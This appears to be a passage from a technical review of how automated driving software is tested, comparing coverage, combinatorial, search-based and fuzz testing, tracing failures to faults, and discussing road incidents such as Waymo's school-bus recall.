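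Coverage testing can also do better than random sampling, since a tester can spread her runs deliberately. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) uses a generator that keeps its starting scenarios well apart, on the grounds that failures often fill a strip or block of the input space. In the earlier example, the system fails only between 43 and 46 km/h. Ten tests spaced 3 km/h apart between 30 and 60 km/h are certain to include a speed in that range, while ten random speeds have a 65% chance of doing so. The advantage of spacing disappears if failures are isolated points, and it shrinks when there are many parameters, because the tests end up far apart however carefully the tester places them.

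If the missing 20% of failures each depend on two values that someone has listed, a covering array of a few dozen tests would include every such pair. If the tester asks a second expert, whose family makes up another 1% of traffic and contains half of the missing failures, 10,000 tests there are expected to find 0.1 failures, 50 times as many of the missing failures as the same number of tests drawn from ordinary traffic. On these numbers, she should spend most of her budget inside the first family and the rest on a broad covering array and other experts' ideas, with random sampling as the lowest priority.

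### Pairs against search in emergency braking

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on two industrial prototypes of automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature much simpler than a complete automated driving system.

The group built one ontology from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. A scenario could have up to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, one crossing from each side. The group converted the ontology into a table of parameters, values and constraints, and all the methods drew their tests from this table.

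A pairwise suite needed 978 tests, and a suite that covered all triples needed 21,418. The group searched with a genetic algorithm that favoured scenarios with a low time to collision. Each run started with 40 scenarios and lasted five generations, and six runs together made one set about the size of the pairwise suite. The group produced ten of these sets for each prototype, as well as ten random sets of 978 tests.

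They distinguished five types of crash: hitting the vehicle in front, and hitting either of the two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car. The figures for search and random testing are averages over ten sets, calculated from the group's results.

| Method | Tests per set | First prototype: crashes | Crash types found | Second prototype: crashes | Crash types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
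| Pairwise | 978 | 36 | 4 of 5 | 77 | 5 of 5 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 of 5 | 1,898 | 5 of 5 |
| Search | about 970 | 198 | 3.3 of 5 | 397 | 3.4 of 5 |
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2.8 of 5 | 34 | 3.1 of 5 |

The search produced 5 times as many crashes as random testing on the first prototype and over 11 times as many on the second, but few additional types of crash. Klück and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrian who crosses from the right. Parked cars can hide this pedestrian, who may also step into the road outside the radar's field of view. Such crashes were easy to find in the first prototype, so the algorithm kept generating new tests from them and rarely explored scenarios with the pedestrian on the left.

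The result for the pairwise suite is uncertain because it comes from only one suite. On the second prototype, that suite included a single frontal collision with the pedestrian on the left, which a different arrangement of the same pairs might have missed.

That type of crash happened in 286 of the 21,418 tests in the larger suite, or 1.3%. At the same rate, the ten random sets should have included about 130 such crashes, but they included none. The random tests obeyed the same constraints and used the same values, so they probably contained a different mix of scenarios, perhaps with fewer in which the second pedestrian was in the car's way. If so, that difference accounts for part of the advantage attributed to covering combinations.

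On the first prototype, the rarest type was a collision with the vehicle in front. The pairwise suite missed it, and the larger suite found it twice in 21,418 tests. Random testing found it once in 9,780 tests, about the same rate. The larger suite is guaranteed only to contain every triple of listed values, so it may miss a crash that needs four particular values. Klück and colleagues nevertheless write that it is guaranteed to cover all five types.

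They also measured how many combinations each method reached. For the first prototype:

| Combinations of | Pairwise | Random | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 values | 100% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| 3 values | 42% | 34.1% | 30.2% |
| 4 values | 13% | 10.8% | 8.9% |
| 5 values | 4% | 3% | 2% |

Random tests covered four-fifths of all pairs of values, and the pairwise suite had only a small advantage for larger combinations. Klück and colleagues note that combinations of four to six values have been enough to expose all faults in servers and databases, but nobody has established the equivalent number for driving.

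Klück and colleagues recommend using search to find failures quickly during development and combinations for a final assessment. That seems reasonable, although the experiment did not compare testing with and without expert guidance. All the methods relied on the same expert model, which left out roads and traffic infrastructure, so none of them could have found a failure caused by a bend or a traffic sign.

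### Seeded faults at a T-junction

Counting crashes can mislead because a hundred of them may have the same cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting known faults into the software and checking which ones the tests expose. York researchers have done this several times to compare situation coverage with random generation.

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) describes a scenario generator for the CARLA simulator that records how often it has used each kind of weather and junction layout, and favours those used least. It triggered about as many seeded faults as random generation, but Tahir and Alexander preferred it because they learned more from it about the system's weaknesses, especially in edge cases.

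Proma and Alexander suspected that Tahir's faults had been too easy to find, and that coverage would do better with subtler ones. They repeated the experiment at a T-junction, where a car with a single camera had to detect another vehicle and brake for it. Each fault changed one setting in the car's perception software.

| Setting | Normal | Tahir's fault | Subtler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence required before the software accepts a detection | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
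| Part of the image in which a vehicle counts as a danger | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance at which a vehicle counts as a danger | 2.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

The prediction was wrong. Random generation revealed more failures with the subtler faults too, though the two methods were close on the second fault. Without a seeded fault, the two methods found similar numbers of failures in two of three runs, and random generation found considerably more in the other. Proma and Alexander conclude that at least this version of situation coverage has no advantage.

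The experiment is a weak test of the general idea. The third fault made the car ignore everything more than 1.5 metres away, which should not make it crash less often, yet the coverage-guided tests produced fewer failures with this fault (27) than with no fault. Random variation or some quirk of this simple car may therefore account for much of the difference between the methods. Proma and Alexander also counted failures, though the car failed often even without an added fault. A better measure would be the number of situations in which the faulty car failed and the normal one did not.

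A small difference would also be unsurprising if random generation picks each kind of weather and each layout with equal probability. Its tests would already be spread fairly evenly, and the coverage-guided generator would only remove the remaining unevenness. The coverage-guided generator would have had a much larger advantage over one that copied real traffic, in which dense fog hardly ever occurs.

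### How practice decides what is enough

No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either experiment on a current driving system. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) shows how little research there is on coverage. The team worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker and searched for studies of end-to-end systems. They selected 16 of the 1,230 papers found in their search on testing methods, and all 16 were about generating critical scenarios. They selected 1 of the 159 found in their search on the completeness of testing.

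Of the 12 open questions that the practitioners proposed, six concerned completeness in general and a seventh concerned the completeness of tests for end-to-end systems. The seventh shared the top rating for importance and urgency, 4.4 out of 5. Two of the more technical questions, on covering the operational design domain (ODD) and on which number defines "enough testing", shared the lowest rating, 2.8. Only five people rated the questions, so the order may not mean much.

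They liked the one study on completeness, which collects recordings of manoeuvres such as lane changes, learns how the parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. But they still could not answer four questions: what the coverage target should be, how much coverage is achievable, how to measure it, and how it relates to safety. The last question is the most important, because if a tester raises her coverage of triples from 42% to 100%, nobody can work out whether, or by how much, that lowers the crash rate.

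Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 test experts, ten of them from industry, for *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*. "At some point one has to say: we tested enough," one said, but the experts had no formal rule for deciding when. Another wanted a way to convert between scenarios and mileage, so that companies could compare their tests with accident statistics. One would have welcomed independent reviewers to certify that a developer had done everything humanly possible. Such a review would assess the developer's effort but leave the remaining risk unknown.

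Regulators can use a list of tests to set a minimum standard. UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. Its test situations include a car that cuts in, a lead car that brakes, and a lead car that changes lanes and reveals a stationary obstacle. It also uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions the system must avoid, so the system is not required to avoid crashes that no driver could have prevented. The standard ISO 34502 takes a broader approach for motorways. It sorts critical scenarios by whether the disturbance affects perception, comes from other traffic or affects control of the vehicle, and concentrates on those that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

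A public catalogue sets the same minimum for every manufacturer, and outsiders can check the results. But it is another list written by experts, and manufacturers who know what is on it may tune a system to pass. De Gelder and colleagues discuss a safety assessment framework, proposed for type approval, that also requires the test scenarios to cover the system's ODD adequately. This is a better requirement if "adequately" can be defined.

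China has a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026. The government issued it in August 2026, and it comes into force on 1 July 2027, according to *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the business news outlet Yicai (Xiao, 2026).

### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, argued in an interview that without a coverage criterion there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Some American companies claim 10 or 11 billion miles of simulated driving without an accident. Sifakis considers such figures meaningless unless a company can relate simulated miles to real ones and say what weather, roads and vehicles the simulations included.

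In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) contrasts neural networks with conventional software, whose testers can check that they have exercised every line of code or every branch. A neural network has no comparable parts, so testers can't tell from its structure what they have missed. They have to choose scenarios instead, and these vary in both the layout of the road and the movements of everyone on it. Random testing can't cover the enormous number of combinations.

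Sifakis's argument also applies to expert guidance. He reports that in experiments, some simulated driving systems passed a difficult scenario but failed after the researchers removed vehicles or increased the distances. This contradicts an assumption engineers often make when they test the worst case, that a system which handles it can handle anything easier. He gives no figures, so it isn't clear how often this happens. If this is common, a developer can't infer much from a pass in the hardest version of a scenario. The objection applies directly to a method that practitioners in Song and colleagues' study particularly valued, which calculates the hardest situations a vehicle could still survive. In simulation, testers can address the problem fairly easily by also running several easier versions of every hard scenario.

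Full coverage of conventional code is weaker evidence that it works than Sifakis suggests. Testing a program that calculates 1/(*x* − 7) with *x* = 3 runs its only line and so achieves full coverage, but the program still fails when *x* is 7. Engineers trust conventional software partly because they can also analyse it mathematically, and Sifakis is right that this is much harder with a neural network.

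A second reply is that coverage can be complete within stated limits. In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar starts from a finite number of logical scenarios and seeks a guarantee for the critical cases within them. One way to get such a guarantee is to know how quickly the outcome can change. Suppose a tester runs the motorway cut-in at every whole metre of gap, and an extra metre of gap can change the closest distance between the cars by at most 3 metres. Every untested gap is within half a metre of a tested one, so its closest distance differs by at most 1.5 metres. If the cars stayed more than 1.5 metres apart in every test, they can't collide at any gap in between.

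This would be a genuine coverage criterion, but it depends on the limit of 3 metres. Engineers can often calculate such a limit for brakes and simple controllers, but usually not for a neural network, which may detect the other car at 20 and 21 metres and miss it at 20.4. The guarantee also applies only within the logical scenario.

The best reply to Sifakis is Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. It needs no coverage criterion, because real traffic supplies situations in the proportions in which they occur, and Sifakis's criticism of simulated miles doesn't apply to it. Once a fleet has driven far enough, there is a scientific basis for calling it safe if "safe" means having fewer serious crashes than people do on the same streets. Sifakis is right that nobody can show a fleet is safe in the sense that testers have ruled out every dangerous situation. Developers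 who want to assess a new release before the public rides in it still have to rely on incomplete evidence from testing.

Sifakis expects progress from regulation and from breaking the task into parts. He told Yicai that China's approach of writing rules and testing compliance is better in the long run than letting manufacturers publish their own statistics. By his own argument, though, passing a fixed set of compliance tests would not show that a robotaxi is safe either. He also has an interest in the matter. In June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from hundreds of vehicles to 100,000 by 2030.

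He says driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. Developers can verify each one separately, but then have to verify the combinations, which is harder. If a combination means one manoeuvre followed by another, there are about 225 (15 × 15), and a tester could report what share she has covered. Caocao is starting with the places where passengers get in and out.

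## The failures found in driving software under test

Testers can list the failures they found even if they don't know what share of dangerous situations they covered. These lists are long; ScenoRITA alone recorded 1,146 violations by Apollo after merging similar ones. But the numbers in different papers are hard to compare because each team chose its own scenarios, pass criteria and system under test. For example, DriveFuzz counts a vehicle as stuck after 20 seconds, and TM-Fuzzer after 60.

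In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (*Empirical Software Engineering*, 2026), Yang, Zhou and Chen ran five fuzz-testing tools under the same conditions. Each tool starts from a set of scenarios, alters them repeatedly and automatically, and checks for violations.

### Five tools under the same conditions

The tools differ mainly in how they choose and alter scenarios:

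- AV-Fuzzer favours scenarios that leave the ego vehicle little room to brake.
- DriveFuzz favours harsh driving, such as hard braking and skidding, as well as near misses.
- SAMOTA uses a cheap statistical model to guess how a run will end before simulating it.
- TM-Fuzzer adds vehicles in front of the ego vehicle during the run and removes those behind it.
- ScenarioFuzz uses a neural network to predict which scenarios are risky.

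Yang and colleagues tested Autoware and two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and LMDrive, in CARLA. InterFuser is a neural network that combines camera and lidar data, with a separate controller that limits it to safe actions. LMDrive is based on a language model and follows driving instructions in ordinary language. The tests used two maps, Town01, which has roads with one lane in each direction, and Town05, which has multi-lane roads. For each map, the researchers created two starting sets of 100 scenarios, and each run lasted ten hours.

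The same six detectors checked the runs for collisions, speeding, illegal crossing of lane markings, running red lights, getting stuck and failing to arrive. Two violations of the same type counted as one if they happened within 30 metres and ten seconds of each other. Autoware drove only in Town01 because the other map's data had faults, and without the red-light detector because the link between CARLA and Autoware's traffic-light software was faulty. The table gives the average number of violations from the two starting sets.

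| Tool | InterFuser, Town01 | InterFuser, Town05 | LMDrive, Town01 | LMDrive, Town05 | Autoware, Town01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 34 | 63 | 52 | 46.5 | 20.5 |
| DriveFuzz | 63 | 63 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 23 |
| SAMOTA | 27 | 26.5 | 39 | 30 | 17.5 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 54 | 116 | 46 | 62 | 33 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 81 | 65.5 | 61 | 64.5 | 36 |

ScenarioFuzz came first in four of the five columns and SAMOTA came last in all of them, so the ranking is not arbitrary. But TM-Fuzzer came anywhere from first to fourth. Its developers had reported that it beat DriveFuzz, and here it did so in Town05 and with Autoware, but not with either end-to-end system in Town01. Multi-lane roads probably suit TM-Fuzzer because the vehicles it adds have room to change lanes and overtake. The ranking also depended on the time limit. With InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz led by 61 violations to 58.5 after five hours, but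 TM-Fuzzer led by 85 to 73 after ten.

Results also varied between starting sets for the same map. SAMOTA found 10 violations by LMDrive from one Town05 set and 50 from the other. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the starting scenarios, but they ran each combination of tool, system and set only once, so it could also be chance. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) repeated one search six times with the same system, type of scenario and time limit, and found between 32 and 150 failures per run. Yang and colleagues recommend using several maps and starting sets, but a fair ranking would also need several runs of each combination.

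The number of violations that two tools both found is not reported, so it is unclear how much a second tool would add. Road coverage gives some indication of how much the tests overlapped. With InterFuser in Town01, the ego vehicle drove over 97% of the map under TM-Fuzzer and 95% under ScenarioFuzz, so the two tools must have shared at least 91% of it. In Town05 the figures were 47% and 36%, so they could have tested entirely different roads. Covering more road did not always reveal more violations. With LMDrive in Town01, DriveFuzz covered 66% of the map and AV-Fuzzer 27%, but they found almost the same number of violations.

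Across all runs with InterFuser, 689 of 1,186 violations (58%) were illegal crossings of a lane marking rather than crashes. About 70% of these crossings happened at junctions, typically because the car steered too little in a turn and ended up in the oncoming lane or against the kerb. In a random sample of 100 violations that TM-Fuzzer found in InterFuser, 44 were lane crossings, 34 were collisions, 17 were stuck vehicles, 4 were red-light violations and 1 was a failure to arrive. None of the tools found any speeding. The detectors did not check for harsh motion, which made up about a quarter of scenoRITA's violations.

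Autoware had about half as many violations in Town01 as either end-to-end system. The missing red-light detector probably explains little of this difference, since red lights were rare in the InterFuser sample.

### Tracing violations to faults

To find the cause of a violation, someone has to replay the run and follow the data through the system. The *DriveFuzz* paper (2022) analyzes each failure by checking whether the sensors read the surroundings correctly, whether the perception software interpreted the readings correctly, whether the planning software found a workable path, and whether the control software sent suitable commands.

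They found 33 new faults this way, of which 17 were in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (a simple driving program that comes with CARLA) and 3 in CARLA itself. The table covers the 30 in driving software. Its last three columns show how many faults had each effect at least once, so one fault may be counted in several columns.

| Origin | Faults in Autoware | Faults in Behavior Agent | Caused a collision | Left the car stuck | Broke a traffic rule |
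|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perception | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| Control | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Planning accounts for more than half of the faults, but mostly because of Behavior Agent, which does little besides planning and control. In Autoware, perception and planning account for almost the same number of faults. The classification has no separate entry for prediction, though prediction errors do occur. In one crash found by scenoRITA, Apollo hit a slow vehicle that it had wrongly predicted would leave the road. In the track experiment with Apollo, planning caused four of the six unsafe runs.

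Here 24 of the 30 faults caused a collision, while most of InterFuser's violations were lane crossings. The systems and detectors differ, and the first figure counts faults while the second counts violations. A single fault, such as a tendency to steer too little, can produce a violation at every junction on the map.

One of the collision faults arose from the interaction between Autoware's perception and planning software. The car was turning at a junction partly blocked by a stationary vehicle, and it clipped the vehicle with the edge of its bumper. The perception software measured distances from the centre of the car, and the planning software treated the car as a point. If a car is 1.8 metres wide and its centre will pass 70 centimetres from an obstacle, the calculated clearance is 70 centimetres. But the side of the car is 90 centimetres from its centre, so the car hits the obstacle.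 Testing perception alone might not reveal the fault, because the distance from the car's centre is correct. Such faults are common in robots too. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often spanned several components even when the repair was in a single file.

In one stuck-vehicle fault, a car driven by Autoware stopped at the bottom of a steep hill and stayed there. The car was still pointing downwards where the road ahead levelled out, so its lidar picked up the road surface. The perception software mistook the surface for a massive obstacle, and the planning software stopped the car. Because the car no longer moved, the software kept detecting the obstacle. Behavior Agent got stuck because it treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green.

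Broken rules included speeding. On certain roads, Autoware's planning software kept raising the target speed above the configured one.

The clearest case of harsh motion involved a puddle. Behavior Agent's car spun its wheels in the water and did not reach its target speed, so the control software kept increasing the power. When the tyres gripped dry road again, the car shot forward and went out of control. Production cars have electronic stability control to prevent this, but Behavior Agent had nothing equivalent.

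Maps can also cause failures. One of CARLA's maps listed a dead end as an ordinary lane, and the ego vehicle followed it until it was stuck behind some gas tanks.

Failures of end-to-end systems are much harder to sort by origin, because one network handles most of the driving task. Yang and colleagues describe how InterFuser's turns went wrong, but not which part of the network caused the errors.

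### Many failures from one fault

Many of the failures found by a search can be similar. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two simple driving programs in a two-dimensional motorway simulator and found about 200 distinct failures of each. They converted every failure into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped similar sequences into about 12 patterns per program. The number of patterns is a better guide than the number of failures to how much there is to repair, although one fault could produce several patterns. For example, a weakness in judging distances might cause trouble both after a cut-in and after sudden braking.

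Merging failures by place and time, as in the comparison of five tools, still counts the same fault again at every new junction. Merging by type of violation can also count one fault more than once, because the same fault can cause different violations. Behavior Agent, for example, could not plan a new route after missing a turn, and it attempted impossible manoeuvres to get back. Depending on what was nearby, this ended in a collision or only an illegal lane crossing.

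Test suites contain similar repetition. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis on lane-keeping software, Ali grouped road sections by their shape and by how the car behaved on them, then ran only a selection. This reduced testing effort by up to 89% while keeping most of the tests that failed.

The opposite mistake is to treat two failures as the same because they have the same label. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to turn one known failure of Autoware into a family of similar tests, so that developers can check whether a repair worked. The program records the cause of the failure, such as another vehicle blocking the ego vehicle's route. A language model then suggests variations in the weather, route or traffic, and fixed rules turn these into scenarios. When the language model received only the failure's label, the new scenario could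 produce a different kind of failure. In one case, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle on the route, but the new scenario produced a red-light violation.

Knowing the cause of a failure helped slightly in reproducing it in new scenarios. The share of scenarios that clearly did so rose by 6.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.10). With borderline cases included, the share rose by 10.6 points (*p* = 0.01). People still had to review the runs to decide which failures shared a cause.

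### Failures that come from the simulator

*DriveFuzz* reports 33 faults, three of them in the CARLA simulator. In one case, Autoware turned left at a junction, drifted off its path and hit a building. A tester would have blamed Autoware without the recorded commands, which showed that it had correctly steered further and further left but that CARLA had not applied the commands properly.

Simulators can also give different results for the same scenario, which testers call flakiness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time as possible causes. If a camera image arrives slightly later than in the previous run, the car may brake later too, and a near miss can become a collision.

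Estimates of how often driving tests are flaky differ widely. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5% for its own tests, depending on the pass criterion. Yang and colleagues set CARLA to advance in fixed time steps, which reduces flakiness but, they say, doesn't eliminate it.

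Flakiness matters most when developers check a repair. Suppose a scenario fails in half of its runs, and a developer makes a change that has no effect on the failure rate. If she then runs the scenario three times, there is a one in eight chance that all three runs pass. Five runs would bring that chance down to about 3%. If the scenario failed in only one run out of ten, she would need 29 runs to bring the chance below 5%.

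Another precaution is to run each scenario in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes this approach, on the reasoning that a result is more reliable if both simulators agree. But a tester who discards every result on which they disagree will also discard real failures that only the better simulator can reproduce.

### Reference drivers and avoidable collisions

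Some simulated collisions happen every time, but the system under test could not have prevented them. Yang and colleagues checked the 100 sampled InterFuser violations by hand and found that the ego vehicle had not caused 12 of the 34 collisions. In a further ten-hour run, it had not caused 9 of 17.

They then tried simple rules for assigning blame. The ego vehicle is responsible if the impact is on its front, not responsible if the impact is on its rear, and responsible for a side impact only if it was moving. The rules removed seven of the nine wrongly reported collisions without losing any of the eight genuine ones. In the remaining two, another vehicle made an illegal turn as soon as TM-Fuzzer had created it.

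The same run seems to show that 61% of all reported violations were false, compared with 13% in the sample. Most of the increase comes from a change in definition. In the sample, every lane crossing counted as genuine, but in the later run, crossings of less than five seconds counted as false.

A driving system that is not to blame for a collision might still have been able to avoid it. In one of the collisions, LMDrive entered a junction legally and another car ran a red light. LMDrive was not to blame, but a careful driver who saw the other car coming might have stopped. Testers can judge whether a collision was avoidable by comparing the system with a reference driver, which is a formula for how a good human driver would react.

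The competent and careful driver in UN Regulation 157 takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in once the other car has clearly left the centre of its lane, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), is a model of a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. It estimates when an attentive person would realise that the situation no longer matched what they had expected, so it responds sooner to a car that swerves across than to one that drifts over. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because real drivers sometimes look away.

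In the motorway cut-in from earlier, with the ego vehicle at 110 km/h and the other car at 85 km/h, the gap closes at 6.9 metres per second. It shrinks by 8.0 metres before the careful driver starts to brake, by 3.7 metres while the braking builds up, and by 1.4 metres at full braking until the two speeds are equal. The driver therefore needs a gap of just over 13 metres when the danger becomes visible to avoid a collision.

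Other researchers use different standards. ScenePilot, described earlier, assumes instant reactions and maximum braking. Humeniuk and colleagues use a safe-distance formula that allows for the other car braking to a complete stop, and they discard any collision that follows a cut-in leaving less than this distance. The table applies all three standards to the same cut-in, assuming the perfect driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

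| Standard | Reaction time | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect driver, as in ScenePilot | None | 3 m |
| Competent and careful driver, UN Regulation 157 | 1.15 s | 13 m |
| Safe distance, as in *Dynasto* | 0.2 s | 49 m |

If the system crashes when the gap is 10 metres, the crash counts as a failure by the first standard, even though the careful driver would have crashed too. At 20 metres, the careful driver would have avoided the collision easily, but Humeniuk and colleagues would discard the crash as the other driver's fault. Their count of valid failures is therefore cautious and probably leaves out many that a developer would want to know about. A count based on a perfect driver is biased towards including too many.

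### Old software and missing sensors

The driving systems in published tests are often several years old by the time the results appear, partly because researchers need open-source software that works with their simulator. Yang and colleagues considered 12 testing tools but had to exclude five that depended on Apollo's own simulator or on LGSVL, whose developers stopped maintaining it in 2022.

Results for one system may not apply to its successor. Ali converted more than 32,000 road scenarios to run in a second simulator and found that pass and fail results on the same roads differed greatly between lane-keeping models. But failures can also survive an update. Apollo 6.0 still broke every traffic rule that version 5.0 had broken.

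Sorokin and colleagues measured what testers can miss when they give the system true positions instead of sensor data. They used two simulators to test Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware that drives a research car at the University of Tartu. The detailed simulator, CARLA, supplied artificial lidar data and fully modelled the car's physics. The simple one supplied true positions and used a basic formula for the car's movement.

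Autoware Mini failed a cut-in test if the time to collision dropped below half a second. Six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that CARLA confirmed. Six searches of the same length in CARLA ran 1,920 tests and found 772 failures. The simulators differed in physics as well as sensor data, so the missing sensors may not explain the whole difference. But a tester who used only the simple simulator would have concluded that Autoware Mini handled cut-ins well.

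The simple simulator also produced false alarms. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, some with Autoware Mini and some with a motion planner called FrenetiX. At most about a quarter of the failures in the simple simulators recurred in the detailed ones. The share may be as low as 6.5%, but the exact figure is uncertain because the paper's percentages do not match its description of the results.

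Their solution is to train a program to predict when the two simulators will agree, and to use the simple one only then. In the same time, this found about twice as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone. It still missed some failures. When they took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of those with a crossing pedestrian failed.

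### What developers confirmed and what tests seldom reach

Developers have confirmed only a small share of the reported failures. *DriveFuzz* reported 33 faults, of which developers had confirmed ten by publication: eight of the 17 in Autoware, two of the three in CARLA and none of the 13 in Behavior Agent, which were awaiting a reply. Four of the unconfirmed faults are failures by Autoware and Behavior Agent to dodge reckless vehicles approaching from behind or the side, which many testers would not count as faults. Yang and colleagues recorded almost 2,500 violations and report no confirmations. There are isolated confirmations elsewhere, such as the map correction that Apollo's developers accepted after scenoRITA's tests.

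Failures that developers haven't confirmed may still be real, because the developers may not answer or may have already replaced the software. But few papers report confirmed faults, which are a better measure of a testing tool than violations.

Developers' records include faults that these tests would rarely find. Chen (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware. Common types included fixes to path planning, the flow of data between parts, and configuration. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in ordinary cars. The largest group, 31%, concerned the interface with different car models, and 26% concerned planning and control. A simulator with one generic virtual car can expose many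 of the planning faults but hardly any of the interface faults.

In ten hours, the five tools ran only 11% of the planning code that Yang and colleagues measured in Autoware, compared with about 59% of the perception code. Some of the remaining planning code may handle manoeuvres that the routes never required. The starting scenarios were also simple, with one other vehicle on the road and pedestrians who stayed on the pavement. No scenario lasted more than ten minutes, so a fault that builds up over hours, such as a slow memory leak, would probably never have appeared.

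## The failures that appeared on public roads

Most published tests use open-source or research software, so they show little about how robotaxis fail in service. Official documents and news reports are better evidence of those failures. They also allow a rough check on expert knowledge, since one can ask whether somebody could have specified each failure's scenario in advance.

Here, a failure is *specified* if the developers had planned for the scenario and the system failed in it anyway. It is *foreseeable* if an expert could have named the scenario but the developers apparently had not specified it or had not made the system handle it. It is *hard to foresee* if even a good team of experts would probably have missed the scenario.

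This sorting involves guesswork because companies do not publish their full test suites. A failure on the road doesn't prove that nobody tested the scenario, because the developers may have run it many times with slightly different timing and seen the system pass.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the road safety agency NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

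Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a weakness in a system that works as built. He added that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". He is clearly right about large fleets. If a car encounters one emergency scene in 100,000 miles (an invented figure), a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week encounters 40 a week.

He gave no counts, places or company names, so outsiders can't tell how often the cars fail at such scenes. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* points out that the details fit Waymo, which has the largest American fleet.

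If so, the failures belong in the specified class. In August 2023, Waymo (2023) described how its cars yield to emergency vehicles and find another way around emergency scenes. Its engineers had learned that first responders find it more reassuring if a car turning around in front of them begins by reversing. Despite this domain knowledge, the cars apparently still got in the way.

One likely reason is that "emergency scene" covers thousands of different situations. A fire engine may stand across one lane or three, with or without cones, and an officer may be waving traffic through or holding it back. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, pointed to another reason in *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), telling KQED that when several of the cars drive one behind another, one confused car at the front can stop them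 all and block the road.

There is no single fix to report. Morrison asked to meet with the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* mentions work on new guidance and performance standards. But Morrison's letter set no pass criterion, such as a time limit for clearing the way for an ambulance.

### The school-bus recall

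American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers who meet a bus with its signals on must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Austin's school district counted 19 violations and Atlanta's schools counted six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

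Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software contained an old rule to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The rule had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was holding the bus up, so the car drove on to make way.

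Any learner driver in Texas has to know about school buses, and Waymo had programmed its cars to stop for them, so this failure was also specified. An expert's scenario could have caught it, but only with the right pass criterion. The requirement has the same form as the red-light rule described earlier:

**G**(signals on ∧ near → (*v* = 0 **U** signals off)).

A car that stops and then leaves too early would pass a simpler requirement that it stop at some point. It would also pass a test that ends five seconds after it stops.

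The failure may also have been rare enough for a moderate number of tests to miss. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If that means 2,000, they had 40,000 encounters in 20 weeks of school. About 30 violations were documented, or one per 1,300 encounters. At that rate, a tester who varied the scenario at random would need about 4,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. The true rate was probably higher, because some violations went unrecorded and the fault was present for only part of those 20 weeks.

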